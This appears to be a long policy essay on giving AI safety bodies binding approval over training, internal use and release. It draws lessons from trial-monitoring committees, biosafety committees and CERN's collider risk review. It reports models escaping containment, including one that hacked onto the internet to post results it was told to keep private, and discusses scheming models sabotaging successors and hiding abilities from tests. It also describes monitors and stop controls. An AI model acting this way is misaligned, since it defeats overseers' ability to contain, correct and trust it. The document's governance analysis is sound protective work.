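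The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme paid for by the NIH, used boundaries of this type. One of its trials gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either a combination of two hormones or a placebo. Many doctors expected the hormones to prevent heart disease. The organisers planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years and have the monitoring committee review the data every six months. They required less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit.

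At the tenth review, on 31 May 2002, z for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm. The trial's own boundary at that point was 2.32. The women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years, about 60% of the planned time, so the result would also have crossed the stricter 2.63 in the table. (This comparison is rough, because statisticians usually measure progress by the number of illnesses and not by years.)

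The committee weighed that number alongside heart disease, strokes and blood clots, which were more common on the hormones, and hip fractures and bowel cancer, which were less common. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes and five fewer hip fractures. An index combining the main outcomes suggested overall harm. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and the NIH ended this part of the programme in July. Doctors still argue about how far the result applies to women who start hormones around the menopause, but the committee's job was to protect the women in the trial.

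In 2000 and 2001, before any boundary was crossed, the committee also had the organisers warn the women about early signs of heart attacks, strokes and clots while the trial continued. An AI safety body could likewise order a warning or a restriction when the evidence is too weak to justify a complete halt.

The boundaries are useful because everyone agrees on them before seeing the results. A sponsor that has accepted a limit of 2.32 can't easily dismiss a result of 3.19. But the boundaries work only for harms that happen often enough to be counted. They might suit monitoring a released model for common failures, but not preventing a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

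### Why do sponsors obey advice?

Most monitoring committees only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. But sponsors seem to almost always follow those recommendations. Open disputes are rare, though confidential proceedings may hide some refusals, so the true rate is uncertain.

Part of the reason is probably that the sponsor hasn't seen the data, so it can't argue that the committee misread them. This gives the committee what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, while the sponsor has formal authority. The sponsor could demand the data, but this would unblind its team and might ruin the trial.

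Ignoring the advice would also be risky for the sponsor. If a committee recommended stopping because patients were dying and the sponsor carried on, the recommendation would be strong evidence in any later lawsuit. The FDA could put the trial on hold, and the hospitals' own review boards could withdraw their approval. Other bodies may also support the committee. In March 2021, the monitoring board for AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial told the company and a government institute that the results the company had announced might rely on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day of the company's announcement, and the company soon revised its estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness from 79% to 76%.

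The third explanation is that a sponsor often has little to gain from continuing a harmful trial, because a drug that harms the people in its own trial is unlikely to win approval. An AI model that worries its testers may still be very profitable. Sponsors' willingness to follow committees' advice is therefore weaker evidence for advisory review at AI developers than it first appears.

The sponsor has also used its power to decide. A second hormone trial in the same programme tested oestrogen alone. In late 2003 its committee could not agree on whether to stop the trial, and no stopping boundary had been crossed. The NIH, as sponsor, decided to stop it in February 2004. The NIH was more cautious than some of its advisers, but the rules would also have allowed it to be less cautious.

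AI developers can't copy the blinding exactly, because they own the model and can test it whenever they like. But they could have outside evaluators send results to the safety body no later than to managers. The example of the monitoring committees suggests that even an adviser can be powerful if it gets early, first-hand information and somebody outside the sponsor would punish the sponsor for ignoring its advice.

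### Local committees for genetic experiments

Biologists set up their own system of local approval at about the same time as the ethics boards. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to restart safely, and the NIH issued rules the following year. An institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

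The rules match the type of approval to the danger. A few of the riskiest experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to fight it, need approval from both the local committee and the NIH. Many other experiments with disease-causing microbes need only the committee's approval before they start. For less risky work, researchers notify the committee when they begin, so its power is closer to a veto than to approval in advance. The safest experiments are exempt. A safety body at an AI developer could use similar tiers to catch risky models without holding up harmless ones.

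The NIH relaxed the rules several times from the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. This is a good counterexample to the claim, often made by critics of safety bodies, that restrictions only ever grow. But the same history makes the committees hard to assess, because if most of the experiments were harmless, a committee that approved everything would also have had an excellent record.

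In 2004, Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred institutions for their committees' minutes. Some committees had hardly met or had approved projects without proper discussion. Some institutions would not provide usable records, although NIH rules required them to release minutes on request. Hammond was looking for failures, but even so, a committee without minutes has trouble proving that it did its job.

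In a more serious case, his later requests to Texas A&M University revealed that a laboratory worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and that the university had broken the law by not reporting the infection to federal regulators. In 2007, the regulators suspended the university's research on dangerous microbes, and it later paid a $1 million penalty. The university had a biosafety committee throughout, but the infection came to light only because an outsider had a legal right to documents.

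Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of new meetings online instead of waiting for a request. This makes it much easier to spot a committee that never meets or never asks a question. Members may respond by writing blander minutes, and minutes can't show whether a judgement was right. The rules apply mainly to institutions that receive NIH funding, so a private laboratory that takes none can often ignore them. AI developers don't rely on research grants, so equivalent rules for them would need to be imposed by law or contract.

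### The collider and the end of the world

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few people worried that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

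CERN asked physicists to examine these dangers, first in a study published in 2003 and again before the collider started in 2008. The second group consisted of John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. They concluded that there was no danger. The group could advise CERN but had no power to stop the collider. All its members except Tkachev, who worked in Moscow, were at CERN, which had spent billions on the project.

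Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest. The law professor Eric Johnson argued in a 2009 article that courts should take account of such conflicts when they can't judge the physics themselves. A federal judge in Hawaii had dismissed a lawsuit against the project in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the machine was safe.

CERN can reasonably reply that very few people understand this physics well enough to do the analysis, and that many of them work at CERN or with it. A committee of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council reviewed the report and endorsed it. The report's reasoning is public, so any physicist could look for a mistake. Its main argument also doesn't depend on trusting CERN. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at similar or higher energies for billions of years, producing as many collisions as about a million LHC experiments, without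 destroying the planet.

That summary of the argument is too simple, because anything a cosmic ray creates would probably fly straight through the Earth, while something made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Mangano and Steven Giddings, a physicist in California, dealt with this for black holes in three steps, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes as three lines of defence. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that argument also failed, a black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

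### When the analysis might be wrong

Ord and colleagues admired this structure but thought that it left out the most likely route to disaster. An expert who puts the risk at one in a billion means that this is the risk if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

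One in a thousand is a fair estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe a flaw that other researchers found in the safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC. That safety case used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

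The actual flaw was that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets are destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the experts had reached the right conclusion despite their error.

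This helps CERN's case, because the formula depends on how likely disaster is *given* a mistake, and most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the world more dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows this probability. They calculate that if society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the LHC argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a separate argument. Most physicists would probably put it far lower, since a flaw in the report would not change anything about the cosmic rays or the stars.

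CERN's physicists did not publish a probability, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even if the physics behind it is excellent, no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small as an overall estimate of risk.

The same reasoning applies to AI at much more ordinary levels of risk. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of serious harm from a model at one in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the case is badly flawed, and a 20% chance of harm if it is, the total risk is slightly over 1%. That is just enough to meet the earlier example's threshold for stopping the model, while the developer's own figure is a hundred times below it. Both percentages are invented, but a 5% chance of a serious flaw seems modest for a field that has no agreed tests.

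Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. CERN's outside reviewers checked an argument that CERN's physicists had already written, which is a useful but easier task. A red team would have started by assuming there was a danger, and its members would have had a professional reason to find a flaw in the argument. It could have included physicists from CERN, because a red team most needs people who understand the machine and would gain something from proving their colleagues wrong.

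## At which stages should an AI model need approval?

A safety body that decides only on public release misses what an AI model does in training and internal use. During reinforcement learning, the model runs code and uses software tools to earn rewards, and the company's staff may then work with it for months before the public can. By contrast, CERN could finish its safety review before it switched on the collider, because the collider did nothing until then.

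In one week of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving unreleased models, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The better known is the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, OpenAI had told a model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. OpenAI acknowledged in August that as models become more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also ...", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

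Internal models could also do slower damage, because developers increasingly use them to write the code for the next models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could plant flaws in its successors or spoil safety research. The known incidents of 2026 were cruder than this prediction. But if it came true, tests before public release might not reveal the damage, because the model could have helped to write those tests.

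Stix and colleagues also expect companies to keep some of their best models for themselves, perhaps without ever releasing them, to gain an edge over competitors. Requiring approval only at public release would leave those models unchecked. Release still needs its own approval because it exposes a model to millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it.

### Five possible gates

Before a large training run starts or continues, the safety body has to decide whether the company could contain the model it might produce. Reviewers can use indirect evidence, such as how smaller models behaved and whether the company's strongest existing models can break out of the training environment. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*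 (2026). Stopping a run wastes computing time and delays every later step, but engineers can resume from a saved snapshot and no customer loses a service. Continuing safely also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The company also has to decide which runs are large enough to need approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that developers' own frameworks called for new tests whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute rose 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

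Developers can measure compute in advance, but it only loosely predicts what a model will be able to do. OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on ability, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each one. OpenAI left the exact levels open, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Before internal deployment, the safety body decides who in the company may use the model, for which jobs, and with what access. OpenAI's employees can connect an internal model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI depends heavily on containment and monitoring during training, but depends more on the model behaving well once staff give it wider access. Reviewers therefore need evidence about what the model tries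 to do when it has the chance. If they refuse approval, the company loses the work the model would have done, which could be substantial if the model would have sped up research.

By the time of public release, reviewers should have records from internal use as well as test results. Because strangers will now be able to use the model, reviewers also need to see how well its safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them. Stopping a release loses the company sales and delays the benefits to users. The company can reduce both losses by releasing the model to some users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and it can usually keep selling its older model.

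Hastings-Woodhouse adds an approval stage for each expansion of a model's permissions, such as access to new systems, data or computing resources. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with an administrator's password. Reviewers can test the model with the new tool in a closed copy of the real system. Refusing usually causes little disruption, because people can carry on with the access they already have. Deciding which changes are major is harder, since engineers connect new tools all the time. Each approval could list the tools and data it covers, so that anything else needs a new approval.

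After an incident, the safety body decides whether the model can return to service. It needs to know what went wrong, whether the repair works, and how far the fault has spread. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misbehaving model was used for, including producing training data and grading other models. Otherwise the company might fix that model but leave its influence in others it helped train.

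Every idle day during a pause is expensive, so managers will want to restart quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assessed each paused workload separately before letting it resume, Help Net Security reported, so safer work didn't have to wait for the riskiest. The incident also showed that at least one earlier argument for safety was wrong, which is a good reason to require more evidence than before.

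None of these gates helps with a problem that arises between two of them, and a committee can't meet within minutes to deal with it. When a model got onto the internet during training in September, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has also built a control that stops further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports.

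Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt a run through a single contact person, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need agreement from increasingly senior people, so a mistaken or malicious halt wouldn't last long.

### Can research, design and production be separated?

AI developers can't easily keep prototypes separate from production, as aircraft manufacturers can, because research, design and production often use the same model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and make later products from it, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff also rely on unfinished models for everyday work such as writing code.

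The same people also work on all three stages. The people who trained a model are often best able to explain its odd behaviour, and updates come too quickly for one department to hand over to the next. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Separate organisations for each stage would probably slow the work without making it safer, as the Soviet split between design bureaus and factories did.

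It is more practical to divide the jobs within each stage.

| Job | Can somebody outside the training team do it? | What this prevents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Rarely | – | Few others have the skills |
| Writing the tests | Mostly | The team training the model on the test questions | Outsiders may not know where to look |
| Running the tests | Yes | The team reporting only its best results | Testers need the exact model awaiting approval |
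| Granting access | Yes | The team adding risky tools for convenience | Each request takes time |

Controlling access is probably the most useful job to take away from the training team, because a company can enforce the division with software. If another department holds the password to a system, the model can't use that system even if everyone forgets the policy. OpenAI's 35-second control has a similar advantage. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own way to stop an experiment.

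OpenAI has also begun to share some of the testing with outside assessors. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four of them to examine models during training and internal use, thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate a risk from those who decide whether to accept it. In 1983, the US National Research Council drew the same distinction for hazardous chemicals, because people who make both judgements may let one distort the other. The council didn't recommend separate staff because it feared the two groups would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate teams, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them talking. The extra coordination seems worthwhile to get a risk estimate that isn't influenced by a desire for the project to go ahead.

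### Two boards that would have to agree

*AI Behind Closed Doors* was written mostly by people at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. It proposes two new bodies to control internal deployment. One, the Internal Deployment Team, would consist of employees with technical or governance skills. Before staff could use a new model, the team would test it, set up technical limits on access, and write a report.

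The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read this report, consult outside experts if it was unsure, and make the final decision. If it approved, it would write a policy saying who could use the model and for what. For example, security researchers might get full access and sales staff none. Afterwards, the board could still review usage, audit permissions and ask for new tests, and software would lock out anyone who broke the policy.

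This is positive approval, but only for highly advanced models. The stricter safeguards also depend on "tripwires", which are danger levels the company sets in advance, so a model that crosses none of them should cause little extra work.

The company could appoint independent experts to the board, or government officials could fill it once models become important to national security. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. They admit in a footnote that an external board can still fail if others can overrule or disband it, and give OpenAI's former board as an example.

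Another weakness of the plan is that the Internal Deployment Team would both test the model and set up the controls on it, so the board would learn about the controls from the people who built them. The company could also staff the team with existing employees. The board should therefore be able to have outsiders repeat some of the tests. Apollo has an interest in such work as one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, but that doesn't make the suggestion wrong.

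Hastings-Woodhouse considers a very different setting, in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and runs it as a single project. She takes no position on whether it should. In her plan, Congress would create a board of technical experts under civilian leadership. Its two main powers would be to approve or forbid the training of a large model at each new compute threshold, and to approve or forbid specific internal uses from a list drawn up in advance. For example, the board could allow a model to help with safety research but forbid it to help make models more capable.

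At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They would do this before and after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. They would also need approval before internal deployment and before each expansion of permissions.

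A supermajority would have to agree at each checkpoint. She doesn't specify its size, but if a board of five needed four votes, two doubtful members could stop a run, whereas it would take three to stop one under a simple majority. She would keep simple majorities for less risky, easily reversed decisions, such as approving a new testing method.

She models the appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, so hers would be much stronger. Her board would also be harder to staff, because people disagree about who is an expert on AI risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

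A government project would have no sales to protect, but it might be racing another country. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept inconclusive tests. Gorbachev's factory inspectors faced the same kind of pressure when the state that employed them needed more goods.

She also thinks developers may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it. If so, a board that followed her rules would have to pause the project until someone could write one, and she accepts and expects such pauses.

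The two plans first require approval at different stages. The Overseeing Board's decision would have come too late to prevent the September escape at OpenAI, which happened during training. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have considered containment before training began, though it might also have missed the flaw.

### What OpenAI now asks for

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said a framework was still being written.

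A safety case is usually an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. Training is harder to cover because the model changes every day, so its developers have to make claims about behaviour that may not exist yet. Claims about containment are easier to support than claims about the model's future behaviour, because engineers can test the containment now by attacking it.

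OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on whether the training might reward bad behaviour, whether the company can contain the model, and whether monitoring would catch it misbehaving. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. It would be better if the dissenter came from a different team, but the Chinese wording doesn't make clear whether they do.

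The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Giving research leaders a veto can't make approval easier, but it adds little independence. Only the head of safety has a main job outside research, and all three belong to management. 凤凰网 reports that the safety case and any incidents should also count in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for the run. This could make them more careful, or more reluctant to report an incident.

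The Safety and Security Committee could read the safety cases but isn't one of the approvers. If OpenAI followed the guidelines strictly, a missing document would stop a run, as under positive approval. It is less clear what would happen if the document was ready but one of the three executives didn't respond.

OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The safety reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November would fill this gap if carried out as described. OpenAI also said then that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. The November statement describes current practice but is vague about who approves, which the September guidelines specify,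 although they are partly a plan.

Outsiders may also struggle to enforce either of them. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it has released, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases".

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three companies planned to test models during training and before and after deployment, and they set conditions for halting development. They also intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, a much weaker commitment than requiring a separate body's approval.

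In 2025, Anthropic's policy also aimed to make models safe for its own employees to use, according to Stix and colleagues, and Google DeepMind had an initial approach to models that might deceive their developers. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 2025 version is a poor guide to who must approve what there today.

### When approval becomes routine

Suppose a company uses every gate and trains six important models a year. Each model needs approval before training, once during training, before internal use, before release, and for each of two changes of access. That makes 36 reviews a year, or about one every ten days, even if nothing goes wrong. Reviewers with this workload may start to approve anything that looks like the previous case.

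David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches. After resigning, he wrote in October 2026 that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson is only one former employee, but he knew the safety reports better than most critics.

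Moving the gates earlier won't remove this pressure. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The planned release date had affected safety decisions long before the final gate.

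Automation can save some time. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness said automation had helped it find "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This is a fair defence for tests that staff repeat on every model, but automation doesn't help much with deciding whether a strange result matters.

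Adding approval gates helps only if they can catch different mistakes. If each of five gates has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous model, and the chances are independent, only about 3% of dangerous models will pass all five. If every gate relies on the same test results and reasoning, half will pass.

thezvi favours many veto points and would add the board and technical staff to OpenAI's three executives, so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. This would probably make the vetoes more independent, but there is a price. If five people each wrongly block 5% of safe runs, and do so independently, together they will block about 23%.

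The company can limit both problems by reserving full reviews for large jumps in capability, new kinds of access, and restarts after serious incidents. Smaller changes could go ahead under conditions that reviewers have already approved. Some decisions can be automated, which avoids reviewer fatigue. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for example, a training run should pause automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

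Testing every stage with mock applications that contain planted flaws would show which reviews catch them. The company could then improve or drop the reviews that never caught anything, and give the others more time.

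## How can the safety body know what it is approving?

A second review is only worth having if it catches faults that the first one missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to release 1,000 models, 50 of which are unsafe, and that its own tests catch 30 of those. The other 20 reach the safety body. If the body gathers its own evidence and catches 14 of them, six unsafe models get through. If it only rereads the developer's results and catches two, 18 get through, even if its formal powers are the same in both cases.

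The 70% applies only to models that the developer's tests have missed, which are probably the hardest to catch. A reviewer who reruns the same tests might catch none of these models, however good the tests are, so a mediocre test of a different kind could be more useful.

Rereading can also be a poor use of money. If the developer improved its own tests to catch 80% of unsafe models instead of 60%, only 1% of all models would be unsafe and slip through, even without a second reviewer.

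The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes between confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer did its tests and whether they support its conclusions, and robustness assessments, which use independent methods. Reviewers doing a confirmatory assessment can still find a lot if they see the raw records, such as that staff skipped a test or ran it on an older version of the model. The 10% in the example is for reviewers who see only a summary.

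### Evidence, staff and time

The table compares what a safety body would need to form its own view with what the public knows about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

| What the body needs | Why | What is known about the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | To try tests the developers didn't think of | The Foundation has a right of reasonable access to models; no public account of the committee running its own tests |
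| Raw test results | A summary may leave out failed runs and odd behaviour | It has asked for more data before final reviews |
| Incident reports | Failures also happen between reviews | Unclear whether it heard the warnings before the Hugging Face attack |
| Its own staff and computing | Somebody has to run the tests and read the logs | No public evidence of full-time staff |
| Time | A late review tends to become a rubber stamp | It has formally requested two delays |
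| Conversations with employees | They know things that nobody has written down | Members meet the safety and security teams regularly |

The committee does better on this list than a typical group of part-time directors would. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quoted suggests that managers could not just ignore the committee's questions. But the committee has to know what to ask for, and most of the people who answer work for the managers it is checking.

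Part-time members also have very little time. If five directors each gave two days a month, they would have 120 working days a year between them, or a little over three days for each of the 36 reviews in the last section's example. That is enough time to question a report but not to test a model. The directors don't have to do the testing themselves, but they need capable testers whose promotions don't depend on the developers.

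### What internal auditors could find

Schuett would give part of this work to internal audit, the third line, which reports to the board. He gives several reasons not to rely on a developer's own tests. The company may never have run the test that mattered, or a model may behave differently with real users than it did in the laboratory. The people who test a model during training often also built it, and they may unintentionally play down a bad result. Most tests also record what a model does but not why, so a model that could detect testing might hide an ability.

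Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security. Schuett worries that staff will treat their safety framework as a box-ticking exercise, because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. An auditor who attends meetings and interviews people might notice this.

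*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices involved in internal auditing. It divides audits into three levels, each of which misses different problems. Most of the examples in the middle column are things that have gone wrong at AI developers.

| What auditors examine | A fault they could find | What they would miss |
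|---|---|---|
| The model | A filter that users can easily get round | Poor protection against theft of the weights |
| The systems around it | Monitoring software that nobody ran on an evaluation | How often attacks on the model's safeguards succeed |
| The company's decisions | A test that went ahead without the required approval | Technical controls that fail despite good paperwork |

Such audits might have caught both Microsoft's unapproved test in India and the missing monitor before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with access to the records could find either fault by checking them against a list of what should have happened, which takes no special insight into neural networks.

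Looking only at decisions can be misleading, though. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but its staff had left known security holes open.

Audit is much weaker against a danger that nobody at the company has imagined. Even if an auditor confirms that staff ran every agreed test correctly, the model may still have an ability that another test would have revealed. An audit also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

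Auditors are also too slow to approve each model. They normally audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so about three models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half of that gap. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent audits for whatever is changing fastest, and automated checks for areas such as access controls.

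If auditors approved releases themselves, they couldn't check those approvals impartially. They are more useful to the safety body if they check, for example, whether the information behind its last five approvals was true. If the body learned that two of those five reports had left out failed tests, it would read the sixth much more skeptically.

How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and technical documents show whether a safeguard is well designed. To find out if the safeguard works, auditors need incident records, interviews and sometimes the model itself. The professional standards call for unrestricted access, but each extra person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and logged sessions. If the company still refuses access, the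 auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is one such compromise. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic gave METR written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. METR mostly didn't inspect the sensitive evidence directly. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but the review's result depends heavily on whether Anthropic's answers were complete.

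Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. This seems sensible because, as Schuett notes, few people know both auditing and AI. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors. Reporting directly to the board may not help much if the head of audit wants to stay on good terms with the chief executive, which is one reason to involve outsiders as well.

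### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin this work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
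| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of a model's alignment after training are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Researchers placed at OpenAI, mainly to help its own staff |

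Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models before release, using their own methods. The embedded assessors should see much more of how OpenAI made the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it will give them access, depending on the assessment, to resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and the responsible engineers.

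The assessors will also have more time than the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Those three researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The three researchers had 18 working days between them, while Apollo's six people would have about 500 if they work full time for the four months.

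METR is the clearest case of a reviewer with its own evidence, because it is allowed to decide what to look for within the agreed training run and to try to provoke bad behaviour itself. Transluce mainly checks OpenAI's tests, though it can also run some of its own.

None of the four appears to have the power to stop a training run or a release. Their influence depends on who reads their findings and what those readers can do.

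### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected tests, safety cases, and many transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs. They have to ask OpenAI for anything more, but they will report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

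Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI may refuse over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the public knows least about those models.

But Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement for binding sign-off, because a body that can halt a release will get information that managers haven't edited. The committee will still need someone who understands the findings and has time to follow them up.

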